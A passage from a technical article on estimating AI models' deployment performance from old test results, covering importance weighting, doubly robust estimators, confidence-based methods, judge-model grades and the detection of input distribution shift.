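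Any gaps that remain after weighting can matter a great deal. Sarig and colleagues demonstrate their software on a simulated survey in which the true average happiness is 56.3 on their scale, but the 1,000 respondents average 48.6. Weighting reduces the average gap between respondents and population from 0.33 to 0.13 standard deviations and raises the happiness estimate to 53.4. The 95% confidence interval, 52.2 to 54.6, still misses the true value. By design, the software limited how closely it fitted the data, which kept the weights stable but left some of the bias.

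If a gap remains, the evaluator can adjust the weights until it closes. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* does this for every feature on a list and stops when each gap is no larger than chance would explain. This corrects only the listed features, so if the list includes length and language separately, long non-English prompts may still have the wrong share.

Normalizing means dividing the weights by their average, so that they average 1. Without it, a model that got every answer right would score 108% if the estimated weights averaged 1.08. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) notes that the unnormalized score is unbiased if the scale of the weights is known, while the normalized score works even if it isn't. Evaluators have to estimate the weights, so normalizing is usually the better choice for them.

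The average weight before normalizing is worth recording because it can reveal a failure of overlap. In the earlier example with no old results in Portuguese, correctly scaled weights would average 0.85, and normalizing would hide the gap by bringing the average back to 1.

Clipping caps the weights so that a few old results can't dominate the score, but the weighted mix then no longer matches deployment. With a cap of 2 in the three-category example, non-English tasks would count for 22% of the total instead of 30%. The effective sample size would rise from 632 to 748, but the score would rise from 67% to 70%, and that 3-point increase is entirely bias. With the same proportions, clipping would reduce the typical error only if the old set had fewer than about 75 results.

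A gentler option is flattening, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a power of 0 gives the raw score. Chen and colleagues object that remedies like clipping don't address the cause of extreme weights, which is poor overlap or too many features. This seems right, but a ceiling still helps protect against a few badly estimated weights. The evaluator should choose the ceiling before seeing the reweighted score, and report the score with and without it.

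### Estimating the error

If the deployment mix is known exactly, the variance of the reweighted score in the three-category example is the sum, over the categories, of

(deployment share)² × success rate × (1 − success rate) / number of old results.

This comes to 0.00034, so the standard error is 1.85 percentage points, compared with 1.29 for the raw score. The 95% confidence interval is about 63.4% to 70.6%. Non-English tasks account for 63% of the variance. If ungraded non-English answers from the same period are available, grading another 100 would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points, whereas grading another 100 short coding tasks would barely change it.

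Software may report a different figure. The formula that Sarig and colleagues use gives 2.04 points because it measures each grade's distance from the overall score of 67%. It therefore counts differences between categories as noise, even though the weights fix each category's share.

The effective sample size gives a standard error of 1.87 points, but the close agreement is a coincidence. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula by assuming that the weights are unrelated to how far outcomes fall from their average. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) criticizes it for ignoring the quantity being averaged. If the model had failed every non-English task, the effective sample size would still be 632, implying a standard error of 2.0 points. The correct standard error would be 1.1 points, because identical results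 add no variance.

Uncertainty about the deployment mix increases the standard error. If the evaluator had estimated the mix from 200 randomly chosen requests, the standard error would be 2.3 points. With 10,000 requests, it would be almost the same as if the mix were known.

When the weights come from a classifier, Sarig and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which also captures the uncertainty in the weights. The evaluator resamples the old results with replacement, does the same for the deployment inputs if they are also a sample, refits the classifier and recomputes the score. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of the scores estimates the standard error. If some customers send many similar requests, the evaluator should resample customers instead of single requests, or the error will look too small. None of these figures includes bias from clipping or from unrecorded features.

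### Adding a model of the outcome

Alternatively, an evaluator can train a model on the old results to predict the chance of success from an input's features, then average its predictions over the deployment inputs. With the three categories, the natural prediction is each category's old success rate, and the average is again 67%. With richer features, this method and weighting usually give different estimates, and either can be wrong.

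A doubly robust estimator combines them. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, developed one for estimating a prediction model's performance in a new population. Writing *h*(*x*) for the predicted chance of success, it is

average of *h*(*x*) over the deployment inputs + average of *w*(*x*) × [*y* − *h*(*x*)] over the old results.

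The first term is the estimate from the outcome model alone. In the second term, *y* − *h*(*x*) is the outcome model's error on an old result, and weighting these errors estimates its average error in deployment.

Suppose the outcome model ignores language and predicts 70% for non-English tasks instead of 40%. The first term is then 76%. The old non-English results are 30 points below the prediction, have a weight of 3 and make up a tenth of the old set, so the second term is −9 points. The total is 67%, which is correct. The total is also correct if the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, because the prediction errors average out to zero for each kind of input.

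If both are wrong, the bias in large samples is

average over the old data of [*w* used − true *w*] × [true success rate − *h*].

If the evaluator in the example gave every result a weight of 1 and used the outcome model that ignores language, the bias would be 10% × (1 − 3) × (40% − 70%), or +6 points, and the estimate would be 73%. Because the error in the weights multiplies the error in the outcome model, the bias is zero if either error is zero, and small if both are fairly small.

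The "either model correct" guarantee still assumes exchangeability and overlap, so an unrecorded feature can make the estimate wrong even if both models are correct about the recorded ones.

The doubly robust estimate also offers no guarantee when both models are wrong, which is probably the usual case. If a classifier gave the non-English tasks a weight of 7 instead of 3, the outcome model that ignores language would be 9 points too high by itself, but the doubly robust estimate would be 12 points too low. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) argues that two wrong models are not necessarily better than one, and describes a simulation in which simple regression beat every doubly robust method. In their reply, *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) accepted that such cases exist but disputed the paper's conclusions. The reply's title indicates that the setting in question is one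 with highly variable weights, which evaluators often face.

The simulations by Morrison and colleagues fit the theory. When they left necessary terms out of one model, the doubly robust estimate remained unbiased, and when they left them out of both, every estimate was biased. They also estimated the error of a lung cancer prediction model among Americans eligible for screening. The standard error was 0.0075 with weighting, 0.0067 with the doubly robust method and 0.0049 with the outcome model alone. The doubly robust method was more precise than weighting, but its protection against a wrong outcome model made it less precise than the outcome model alone.

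Evaluators of language models can improve the outcome model with cheap automated grades. Guerdan and colleagues ask a language model to rate each answer as a person with given characteristics would, and use that rating as another feature for predicting the human one. A poor automated rating makes the predictions less accurate, but it doesn't replace any human ratings. Zhang and colleagues also combine deployment weights with automated signals, but use the signals only to reduce variance. If the weighted automated scores are higher on the graded items than on the whole test set, Zhang and colleagues adjust the estimate to compensate.

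A flexible outcome model needs one more precaution. If it trains on all 1,000 old results, it may memorize their grades. Its errors on those results will then be close to zero, and so will the second term, however poor its predictions are for new inputs. Cross-fitting avoids this by never testing a model on the results it was trained on. The evaluator does the following:

1. Split the old results at random into, say, five groups of 200.
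2. Set one group aside. Train the outcome model on the other 800 results, and estimate the weights from those 800 inputs and the deployment inputs.
3. Compute the doubly robust estimate, using the 200 results set aside for the second term and all the deployment inputs for the first.
4. Repeat for each of the other groups, and average the five estimates.

Every old result contributes to the second term exactly once, so the evaluator doesn't have to discard any data. Near-copies of a prompt should go in the same group, since otherwise the outcome model can still memorize a grade from one copy and reproduce it on another.

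## How accurate reweighted scores have been on AI systems

Shi and colleagues ran perhaps the most direct test of reweighting on language models. They used four models from CodeLlama, a family of open coding models from 2023, and two collections of programming tasks. The first was BigCodeBench, with 1,140 tasks, and the second was Evo, their name for a 992-task combination of the HumanEval benchmark and seven related sets. They weighted each model's scores on one collection to predict its average on the other, and then did the same in reverse.

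The predictions were off by an average of 1.1 points on a 100-point scale. The error may be small because the two collections had similar averages to begin with. If a model averages 40 on one benchmark and 41 on the other, the unweighted old score is off by only one point. Any reweighting method should therefore have to predict better than the unweighted old score.

Shi and colleagues don't report that comparison, but one of their baselines, a linear regression, probably amounts to it. The table gives both sets of errors in points, with a plus sign where the prediction was too high.

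| Model | BigCodeBench to Evo: weighted | BigCodeBench to Evo: regression | Evo to BigCodeBench: weighted | Evo to BigCodeBench: regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | +1.1 | −0.5 | −1.9 | +0.5 |
| 13B | +0.7 | −2.2 | −1.6 | +2.2 |
| 34B | +0.3 | −3.4 | −0.7 | +3.4 |
| 70B | +1.1 | +0.9 | −1.5 | −0.9 |

The regression's errors are equal and opposite in the two directions, as they would be if it just returned the average of the benchmark it started from. Its error in one direction would then be the BigCodeBench average minus the Evo average, and reversing the direction would flip the sign. This isn't proof, because a method that closed the same fraction of the gap both ways would also have equal and opposite errors. However, two other baselines, ridge regression and a maximum entropy model, have the same errors to within rounding, and it is hard to think of another reason for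 three methods to agree so closely.

If this reading is right, the two benchmarks differed by only about 1.75 points on average, and weighting reduced the error from 1.75 to 1.1. It helped with the 13B and 34B models and made the predictions worse for the 7B and 70B models, in both directions. (A few entries vary between tables in the paper, but this pattern doesn't change.)

The weights seem to carry some real information about deployment performance. They moved the estimate in the right direction for three of the four models, and furthest for the 34B model, which had the largest gap. But the weights depend only on the prompts, so the eight predictions are closer to two independent trials than to eight.

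The result also depends on the settings. The method uses random draws to estimate how common each prompt is, and the 1.1-point figure comes from 10 draws. Using 5 draws gives about the same error, but the other four settings that Shi and colleagues tried give average errors of 1.75 to 2.5 points, no better than using the old score unchanged. With 100 draws, which should approximate the true frequencies best, every error is within a point of the regression's. Shi and colleagues also chose the cap on the weights after comparing errors at several caps, which an evaluator with no grades for the new benchmark couldn't do.

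All of these figures are for CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution. Close resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to pass its tests. Shi and colleagues measured the share of programs that pass, known as pass@1, for the 7B model only. The errors were −2.2 and +2.1 points, again nearly equal and opposite. The errors on a score for security flaws followed the same pattern, at about −4 points in one direction and +4 in the other. There is no baseline for either measure, but the weights may have corrected very little.

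Smaller test sets made the predictions much worse. When Shi and colleagues drew random subsets of both collections, the average error was 1.8 points with 700 prompts from each, 2.3 with 500, 4.0 with 300 and 10 with 100. Even if scores were spread as widely as possible between 0 and 1, chance alone would make two samples of 100 differ by less than 6 points on average, so much of the error at that size probably comes from the weights. Many evaluators have only a few hundred graded results, so their errors are likely to be larger than the 1.1-point average.

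### When weighting beats the old score

The best evidence that weighting can help comes from much simpler AI systems. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of classifier on US census records from 2015, for tasks such as predicting income or employment in each of the 50 states. They used records from 2016 as the old test set and estimated each classifier's accuracy on successive batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. After dropping the smallest datasets and the classifiers that did worse than chance, they had 959 combinations of classifier and dataset, with more than 36,000 batches.

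The shift was real, since the population had changed from year to year, and Białek and colleagues had the correct answers to check every estimate. But nobody was using these classifiers in deployment. The comparison also included the old accuracy, unchanged, as a baseline.

Errors here are in standard errors, the typical chance fluctuation in one batch's accuracy. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. The old accuracy was off by 1.62 standard errors on average, and the weighted accuracy by 1.04. Even a perfect estimate would be off by about 0.8, because each batch's accuracy fluctuates by chance. Weighting therefore removed roughly 70% of the avoidable error.

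Reweighting helped on the batches where accuracy had changed noticeably. When accuracy had moved by less than two standard errors, or about 1.8 points at 80% accuracy, the old score was good enough. The gap between the two coding benchmarks was about that size, which may explain why reweighting didn't consistently help there.

Census records are also much easier to weight than prompts. Each record has a modest number of columns, such as age and occupation, while Shi and colleagues described each prompt with 768 numbers. Białek and colleagues recommend their own method mainly for data with few features.

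The experiments by Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is a real obstacle for text. They created shifts in two public datasets of conversations, PRISM and DICES, by changing the mix of conversations and of raters. In PRISM, for example, the old set came from conversations in which users had been asked to raise controversial topics, and the target was conversations in which they had not. Weighting alone was far less accurate than the unweighted average on PRISM, as the previous section described. It was also less accurate on DICES, with an average error of 0.17 on a four-point safety scale, against 0.10 for the unweighted average.

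Their doubly robust estimate, which adds a model of the ratings, had a smaller error than the unweighted average on both PRISM and DICES. The error fell from 1.30 to 0.46 points on PRISM's 100-point helpfulness scale, and from 0.10 to 0.02 on DICES. The conversations are real in both cases, but GPT-5 produced the PRISM ratings by playing raters of different ages, races and levels of education. DICES has human ratings, 25 for each of 300 conversations.

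Ulichney and Coston trained a model on patients from one hospital in eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to intensive care units across the US, and estimated its error at three other hospitals whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. These differences were real, but in their first experiment they simulated the patients' outcomes so that they would know the true error at each hospital. They also hid some outcomes at the original hospital, to reflect the fact that doctors don't test everyone.

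The doubly robust estimate was the least biased at all three hospitals. Weighting alone was clearly biased, even though it was designed to correct for both the shift and the hidden outcomes. The doubly robust estimate's advantage was less clear in total error, which also includes random variation. A method that corrected for only one of the two problems did about as well at two of the hospitals, and the uncertainty at the third was too large to tell which was better. Ulichney and Coston didn't include the unadjusted average in this experiment, so the results don't show how much accuracy an evaluator would lose by making no correction.

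They did include it in a second experiment, which used real laboratory results. One task was to predict high levels of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. At two of the new hospitals, the unadjusted error was well below the doubly robust estimate. If the doubly robust estimate is right, an evaluator who reused the old figure would have thought the model safer than it was. But the true error was unknown, because doctors had ordered the test for only some patients. The new hospitals presumably have results for the patients they did test, so a partial check looks feasible.

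### Whether the confidence intervals can be trusted

An estimate can be close to the truth and still have a misleading confidence interval. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated trials in which it contains the true value, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval. Guerdan and colleagues measured coverage over 40 trials in each setting.

They compared their method with PPI++ and RePPI, two versions of prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference averages automated ratings over the new items, then uses a smaller set of human ratings to correct the automated ones. Both versions assume that the human-rated items are a random sample of the target population, which an old test set usually isn't.

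| Method | PRISM: average error | PRISM: coverage | DICES: average error | DICES: coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unweighted average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated in two parts | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The unweighted average had zero coverage on PRISM, even though it was off by only 1.3 points out of 100, because its interval extended only about 0.75 points either side of the estimate. More ratings would have narrowed the interval without moving it closer to the true value. The better doubly robust method had intervals only 13% wider, but they were centred closer to the true value.

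The last two rows differ only in how the weights were computed. The better version uses the direct method from the previous section. The weaker one estimates the shift and rater dropout separately and divides one by the other, which magnifies the errors in both. On DICES, this made its coverage worse than RePPI's.

Even the best method's intervals missed the true value in about one in seven DICES trials. Coverage fell short under two main conditions. One was a large shift; the intervals were reliable only when the shift was moderate. Guerdan and colleagues measured the shift with the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly how much the old inputs and raters would have to be rearranged to match the new ones. Its scale depends on how the text is embedded, so an evaluator can't apply the failure point from these experiments to other data.

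The other was poor automated ratings. The method reached valid coverage on both datasets once the automated ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ones. In the main experiments, the researchers made the automated ratings by adding noise to the ratings that counted as human. When they asked real models to rate the DICES conversations, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 and GPT-4o Mini's had 0.23. Some of the real models still gave about the same coverage as artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6, so coverage must depend on more than correlation.

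These coverage figures may be slightly optimistic. Guerdan and colleagues chose a weaker model for part of the calculation partly because it improved coverage, and they could measure coverage only because they knew the true averages. In their fully synthetic data, some simpler methods had better coverage when more raters dropped out, because two biases cancelled and the remaining ratings happened to average close to the target. An evaluator who saw such a method succeed once could easily overestimate its reliability.

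### Using the model's own confidence

Some other methods don't use weights. Many classifiers give a probability that each prediction is correct, and if those probabilities are accurate, their average over the new inputs estimates the classifier's accuracy on them. The probabilities are usually too high, so the evaluator first corrects them using old graded data. For example, if a classifier's average probability on the old data is 90% but only 80% of its predictions are right, the evaluator could subtract 10 points from every probability on the new inputs and then average the results.

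The early versions had mixed results. Białek and colleagues tested several on the census data, where doing nothing gave an error of 1.62 standard errors. A 2021 method that subtracts the average overconfidence, and in their version also fits a regression, had an error of 1.13. A 2022 method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of old predictions above it equals the old accuracy, then reports the share of new predictions above it. Its error was 1.58, barely better than doing nothing. A 2023 method based on optimal transport had an error of 2.10, worse than doing nothing.

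*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison, covering image classification and the outlining of organs and lesions in medical scans. The paper's own tool corrects the confidence scores separately for each predicted class and averages several corrected versions. Separate corrections matter when some classes are rare, because a classifier tends to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. On the classification tasks, the tool's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.09 percentage points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method.

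Most of the shifts behind these figures were artificial. Li and colleagues tested classification under 197 shifts, nearly all of them digital corruptions of small photographs. The real shifts were seven collections of skin images from different institutions. They also chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, and someone without deployment grades would have to choose without knowing which worked best. Their simplest baseline is the classifier's uncorrected confidence, and they don't report how far off the old accuracy would have been. A 3-point error could therefore be much better than using the old accuracy unchanged, or no better.

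These methods are weakest when the mix of inputs changes, which is the problem reweighting is meant to solve. Li and colleagues designed theirs for acquisition shifts, such as a new scanner used on the same kinds of patients, and they advise users to make sure the population hasn't changed. In one test of an extreme change in mix, they kept only the two rarest of ten classes. The older methods were off by 27.0 points on average, and the versions with class-by-class corrections were off by 21.7. For severe shifts, they recommend grading a small sample of new inputs.

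It is possible to combine confidence scores with weights, and this gave the best result on the census data. The method that Białek and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Estimate importance weights for the old inputs.
2. Use the weighted old results to learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence.
3. Apply that correction to the confidence scores on the new inputs, and average them.

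Its error was 0.97 standard errors, compared with 1.04 for weighting alone and 1.08 for confidence scores corrected without weights. On the F1 score, which suits tasks with a rare class, its advantage over weighting alone was larger (0.90 against 1.07). One likely reason is that a grade is either 0 or 1, while a confidence score can be anything in between, so a few heavily weighted results cause less random error when they are confidence scores.

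It isn't clear how well this would work on language models. A classifier chooses from a fixed list and gives each option a probability, but a chatbot writes free text and can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Li and colleagues leave tests on large general-purpose models to future work.

### Deployment scores from cheap automated grades

For language models, a judge model's ratings are an obvious substitute for confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues show how to add them to a deployment-weighted score. Suppose an evaluator has reliable grades for a random part of a test set and judge scores for all of it. After weighting, the reliable grades average 70%. The judge's scores average 75% on the graded items but 72% on the whole set, so the graded items were probably a little easier than the rest. If a 1-point difference in the judge's score predicts a 0.8-point difference in the grade, the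 evaluator subtracts 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points from 70% and reports 67.6%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this reduces random error in large samples, but they haven't tested it. Their experiments cover a related task, estimating how accuracy varies with a feature such as difficulty or question length. They used 500 items from each of eight benchmarks and three models (Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B), with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Their method's average squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than that from using only the reliable grades. It did better in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of grades.

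An evaluator shouldn't expect the same gain for a deployment score. In the experiments, the aim was to recover the results that grading all 500 items would have given. But the 500 items are themselves only a sample, and for a deployment score that adds error which the judge can't remove. The theorem gives the gain in efficiency as

1 / [1 − (1 − share graded) × *R*²],

where *R*² is the share of the variation in the weighted grades that the judge's scores explain. With 200 of the 500 items graded and an *R*² of 0.5, the gain is 1 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or about 1.4. Even a perfect judge could do no better than 2.5, because that is equivalent to grading all 500 items instead of 200. With the same number of grades, the measured gain in the experiments was 5.4.

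The theorem also assumes that the evaluator knows the weights exactly. This is reasonable if the weights come from counting a few categories in a very large log. If they come from a classifier trained on embeddings, the judge's scores don't correct errors in the weights, and the formula doesn't account for those errors.

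## Detecting a shift in deployment inputs

A company that has reweighted its old results still has to notice when its traffic changes again. Without grades from deployment, it can only compare inputs, and a difference in the inputs may not affect the score.

### Comparing old and new inputs

The simplest check compares the two datasets one recorded feature at a time. For language or task type, the evaluator compares the share of inputs in each category. For a numeric feature such as prompt length, the evaluator usually uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40% of old prompts but 65% of new ones are under 100 words, the gap at that length is 25 percentage points. These checks show which features changed, but they can miss a change in how features combine. For example, the shares of long prompts and German prompts could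 each stay the same while the share of long German prompts doubled.

The kind of classifier used to estimate the weights can pick up such combinations. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn it into a test:

1. Take equal numbers of old and deployment inputs, and hold out a random part of them.
2. Train the classifier on the rest.
3. Measure its accuracy on the held-out inputs.
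4. Check whether that accuracy is higher than chance would explain.

If nothing has shifted, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on *n* held-out inputs varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1 / (2√*n*). The test statistic is therefore

*z* = (accuracy − 0.5) × 2√*n*,

and a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

In the earlier example, the old set was 60% short coding tasks, 30% long coding tasks and 10% non-English tasks, and deployment was 30%, 40% and 30%. The classifier does best by guessing "old" for short coding tasks and "deployment" for everything else. This is right for 60% of old inputs and 70% of deployment inputs, or 65% overall. If it gets 130 of 200 held-out inputs right, *z* is 0.15 × 2 × 14.1, or about 4.2. Random guessing would do at least this well less than once in 50,000 tries.

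A kernel two-sample test needs no training. The evaluator chooses a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two inputs are, and computes

average similarity among old inputs + average similarity among new inputs − 2 × average similarity between old and new.

This quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is close to zero if the two sources are the same. To find out how large it can get by chance, the evaluator shuffles the source labels many times and recomputes it after each shuffle. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) notes that this procedure is valid at any fixed sample size.

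Choosing the kernel is difficult. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared research papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning, the classifier test detected the difference in every trial. The full kernel test detected it in 91% of trials, and a faster approximation in 26%. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, added up to 20 years to the ages in a census dataset and left the other 13 features alone. A kernel test with default settings almost never detected the change, while the single-feature Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days. It therefore makes sense to run the single-feature checks even when also testing all the features together.

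The spread of the importance weights indicates, through the effective sample size, how much reweighting will reduce precision, but it doesn't test whether a shift has happened.

### Why a detected shift may be harmless

The next table uses the success rates from the example (90%, 70% and 40%) and varies only the deployment mix. The last column gives the standard error of the reweighted score in percentage points, assuming the mix is known exactly.

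| Short coding / long coding / non-English | Best classifier's accuracy | Reweighted score | Effective sample size | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 / 30 / 10 (no shift) | 50% | 79% | 1,000 | 1.19 |
| 59 / 31 / 10 | 50.5% | 78.8% | 1,000 | 1.20 |
| 30 / 40 / 30 | 65% | 67% | 632 | 1.85 |
| 78 / 0 / 22 | 65% | 79% | 668 | 1.44 |
| 90 / 10 / 0 | 65% | 88% | 723 | 1.13 |

The classifier test can't distinguish the last three rows, even though the score falls by 12 points in one, stays the same in another and rises by 9 in the third. Białek and colleagues likewise object that drift measures in general give neither the direction nor the size of the change in performance.

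The second row shows a trivial shift that becomes statistically significant with enough traffic. If the company compares 100,000 logged requests with the old set's exact mix, the 1-point drop in short coding tasks gives a *z* of about 6.5 but changes the score by only 0.2 points. But with only 40 held-out inputs, the classifier test would miss the 12-point drop about 40% of the time, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula.

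A shift in a feature unrelated to success can be easy to detect but have no effect on performance. For example, a classifier could identify deployment inputs almost perfectly from the header that the company's app adds to requests.

The classifier's accuracy does limit how much the shift can change the score. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) shows that the best possible accuracy is (1 + *d*) / 2, where *d* is the total variation distance, the share of inputs that would have to change kind to turn one mix into the other. If the success rate on each kind of input stays the same, the score can't change by more than *d*. An accuracy of 65% therefore allows a change of up to 30 points, and 51% allows at most 2. But a trained classifier may be much less accurate than the best possible one, so low accuracy indicates a small shift only if the classifier is good.

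### How well drift alarms predict lost accuracy

Recent tests on real data suggest that drift alarms are poor predictors of harm. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on 14 shifts in tables, images and text, using two pretrained models that classify rows of a table. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 points, and seven did. A kernel test detected each harmful shift in at least 68% of trials, but it also raised an alarm in every trial on five of the seven benign shifts, including one where accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

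Accuracy falls only if traffic moves towards inputs the model gets wrong, but a drift detector responds to movement anywhere. Nguyen and colleagues propose a detector that briefly retrains part of the model and checks how easily it can be made to contradict its own predictions on the new inputs. With the better of the two models for each dataset, the detector raised no alarm in at least 92% of trials on four of the seven benign shifts, but on two others it raised one almost every time. These results may overstate how well it works, because the researchers chose its learning rate using data they knew had shifted. The detector also needs access to the model's weights, which a company using a closed model doesn't have.

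*Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) measured how far road-traffic readings shifted, for instance between weekdays and weekends, and how much two forecasting models' errors grew. Across 18 evaluations, larger shifts tended to come with smaller increases in error (rank correlation −0.51). Averaging the two models leaves only nine data points, and the correlation is then indistinguishable from zero. The largest weekend increase in error, 29% for one model, came with the smallest measured shift in its dataset.

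Part of the explanation is specific to these models, which rescale each stretch of readings before forecasting. If every reading rises by 100, the measured shift is 100, but the forecasts also rise by 100, so the error stays the same. Bishi and colleagues also cite a study that found a correlation above 0.60 when comparing separate datasets. We can't infer much about language models from either result, though a language model may also perform the same after a change that looks large in an embedding.

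Detectors also miss harmful shifts. In a simulation, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found that the share of a classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, but no monitor gave a reliable signal. Checks on 22 separate features produced occasional alerts even before the drift began. Larger samples help. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), detection rates generally rose with the number of images in each batch.

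An alarm can also prompt the wrong response. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors that monitor a model's error rate, after tuning them to avoid false alarms on stable data. The detectors still raised alarms when only the mix of inputs changed, and their users would take such an alarm as a reason to retrain the model. An evaluator could similarly discard old results that only need reweighting.

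### Checking every week

A test with a 5% type I error rate is meant for a single use. If an evaluator runs it on a fresh sample every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated indefinitely.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured the problem in language model evaluation, where a company may want to know whether its judge model's grading has changed. Rerunning a standard test on a rolling window after every new grade produced a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. When the judge had changed, 16 of 60 apparent detections came before the change.

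Fixed thresholds can be worse. The population stability index, a popular measure in industry, adds up the differences between two histograms, and companies often treat a value above 0.2 as drift. Singh ran it daily for 30 days on data with no drift. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than one with 250. The threshold isn't adjusted for how much a histogram of 50 records varies by chance.

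If the evaluator knows how many checks there will be, the simplest method is to divide the 5% equally among them, which is called a Bonferroni correction. For 52 weekly checks, each test then has a type I error rate of about 0.1%. This reduces power, so in the three-category example, the number of held-out inputs needed per check to detect the shift 80% of the time rises from 67 to about 170.

Sequential tests let the evaluator check for a shift as often as they like. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) describes one as a betting game. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money. In each round, a coin flip decides whether the next input comes from the old set or from deployment, and a classifier trained on earlier rounds guesses which. The evaluator bets part of the money on the guess. If they bet 30%, a right guess multiplies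 the money by 1.3 and a wrong one by 0.7.

If nothing has shifted, the game is fair and the average amount stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every input and declare a shift when the amount reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts. Detecting a shift takes roughly 66 inputs with a classifier that is right 65% of the time, and about 15,000 with one that is right 51% of the time and a stake of 2%. A real classifier also needs time to learn the difference.

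The game uses up old inputs, so a test set of 1,000 will run out. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes a version that compares new data with one fixed reference set. It also warns against adding new data to that set, because inputs that arrive after a shift will then make later shifted inputs look normal.

A sequential test that controls false alarms can still raise alarms about shifts that don't matter. Given enough traffic, a good test will detect any real difference that its classifier can learn, including the trivial 1-point shift in the table. Some newer methods therefore monitor estimated errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses predicted errors in place of true ones and adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for bad predictions.

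### A trigger or a continuous rule

An evaluator who planned to grade 1,000 inputs might respond to a shift by grading more. A yes-or-no trigger would add, say, 500 inputs if a drift test is significant. A continuous rule would enlarge the evaluation in proportion to the precision lost, for example by multiplying 1,000 by the average squared weight.

If nothing has shifted, a single test at the 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of adding 500 unnecessary grades, an average of 25 per test. With weekly tests, the company has a 93% chance of enlarging the evaluation unnecessarily at least once in a year. The trigger also adds 500 grades for the 1-point shift if the logs are large enough for the test to detect it, while the continuous rule adds less than one grade.

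The continuous rule wastes some grades almost every time, because estimated weights are never exactly equal. Chance alone raises the average squared weight by roughly the number of features times (1 / old inputs + 1 / deployment inputs). Three categories count as two features, so with 1,000 old inputs and 200 from deployment, the rule adds about 1%, or 12 grades. With 50 features it adds about 30%, or 300 grades, which is much more than the trigger adds on average for a single check.

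Kojima and colleagues simulated a continuous rule of this kind for hybrid-control trials. Even when they meant the old and new patients to have the same covariates, applying the rule halfway through enrollment raised the planned size from 211 to 235. Applying it after 30% of the patients had enrolled raised the size to 246, and after 70%, to about 230. They explain that the match wasn't exact, so some of the increase was a response to real differences. But a real difference would call for about the same increase at any stage. Extrapolating from the three figures suggests that real differences accounted for only about 8 of the 24 extra patients at the halfway point, and noise in the weights accounted for the other 16.

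A rule for enlarging an evaluation should depend on the precision of the score, because more grades can only reduce random error. If the score has fallen from 79% to 67%, the evaluator should report 67% and collect more grades only if the standard error is now too large. In the fourth row of the table, the score is unchanged but the standard error has risen from 1.19 to 1.44 points, so the change in the score is a bad guide to whether more grades are needed.

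The effective sample size is a better guide, but it can also lead the evaluator to add grades unnecessarily. In the last row it falls to 723, so the continuous rule would add 38% more grades. Yet the standard error is lower than with no shift, because most of the deployment inputs are short coding tasks, on which the model nearly always succeeds. The evaluator can avoid this by setting a limit on the standard error, such as 1.5 points, and adding only enough grades to get back under it. Of the mixes in the table, only 30 / 40 / 30 would then require more grades. The calculation uses old grades and new inputs but no new grades, so the evaluator can't learn from it which model is winning.

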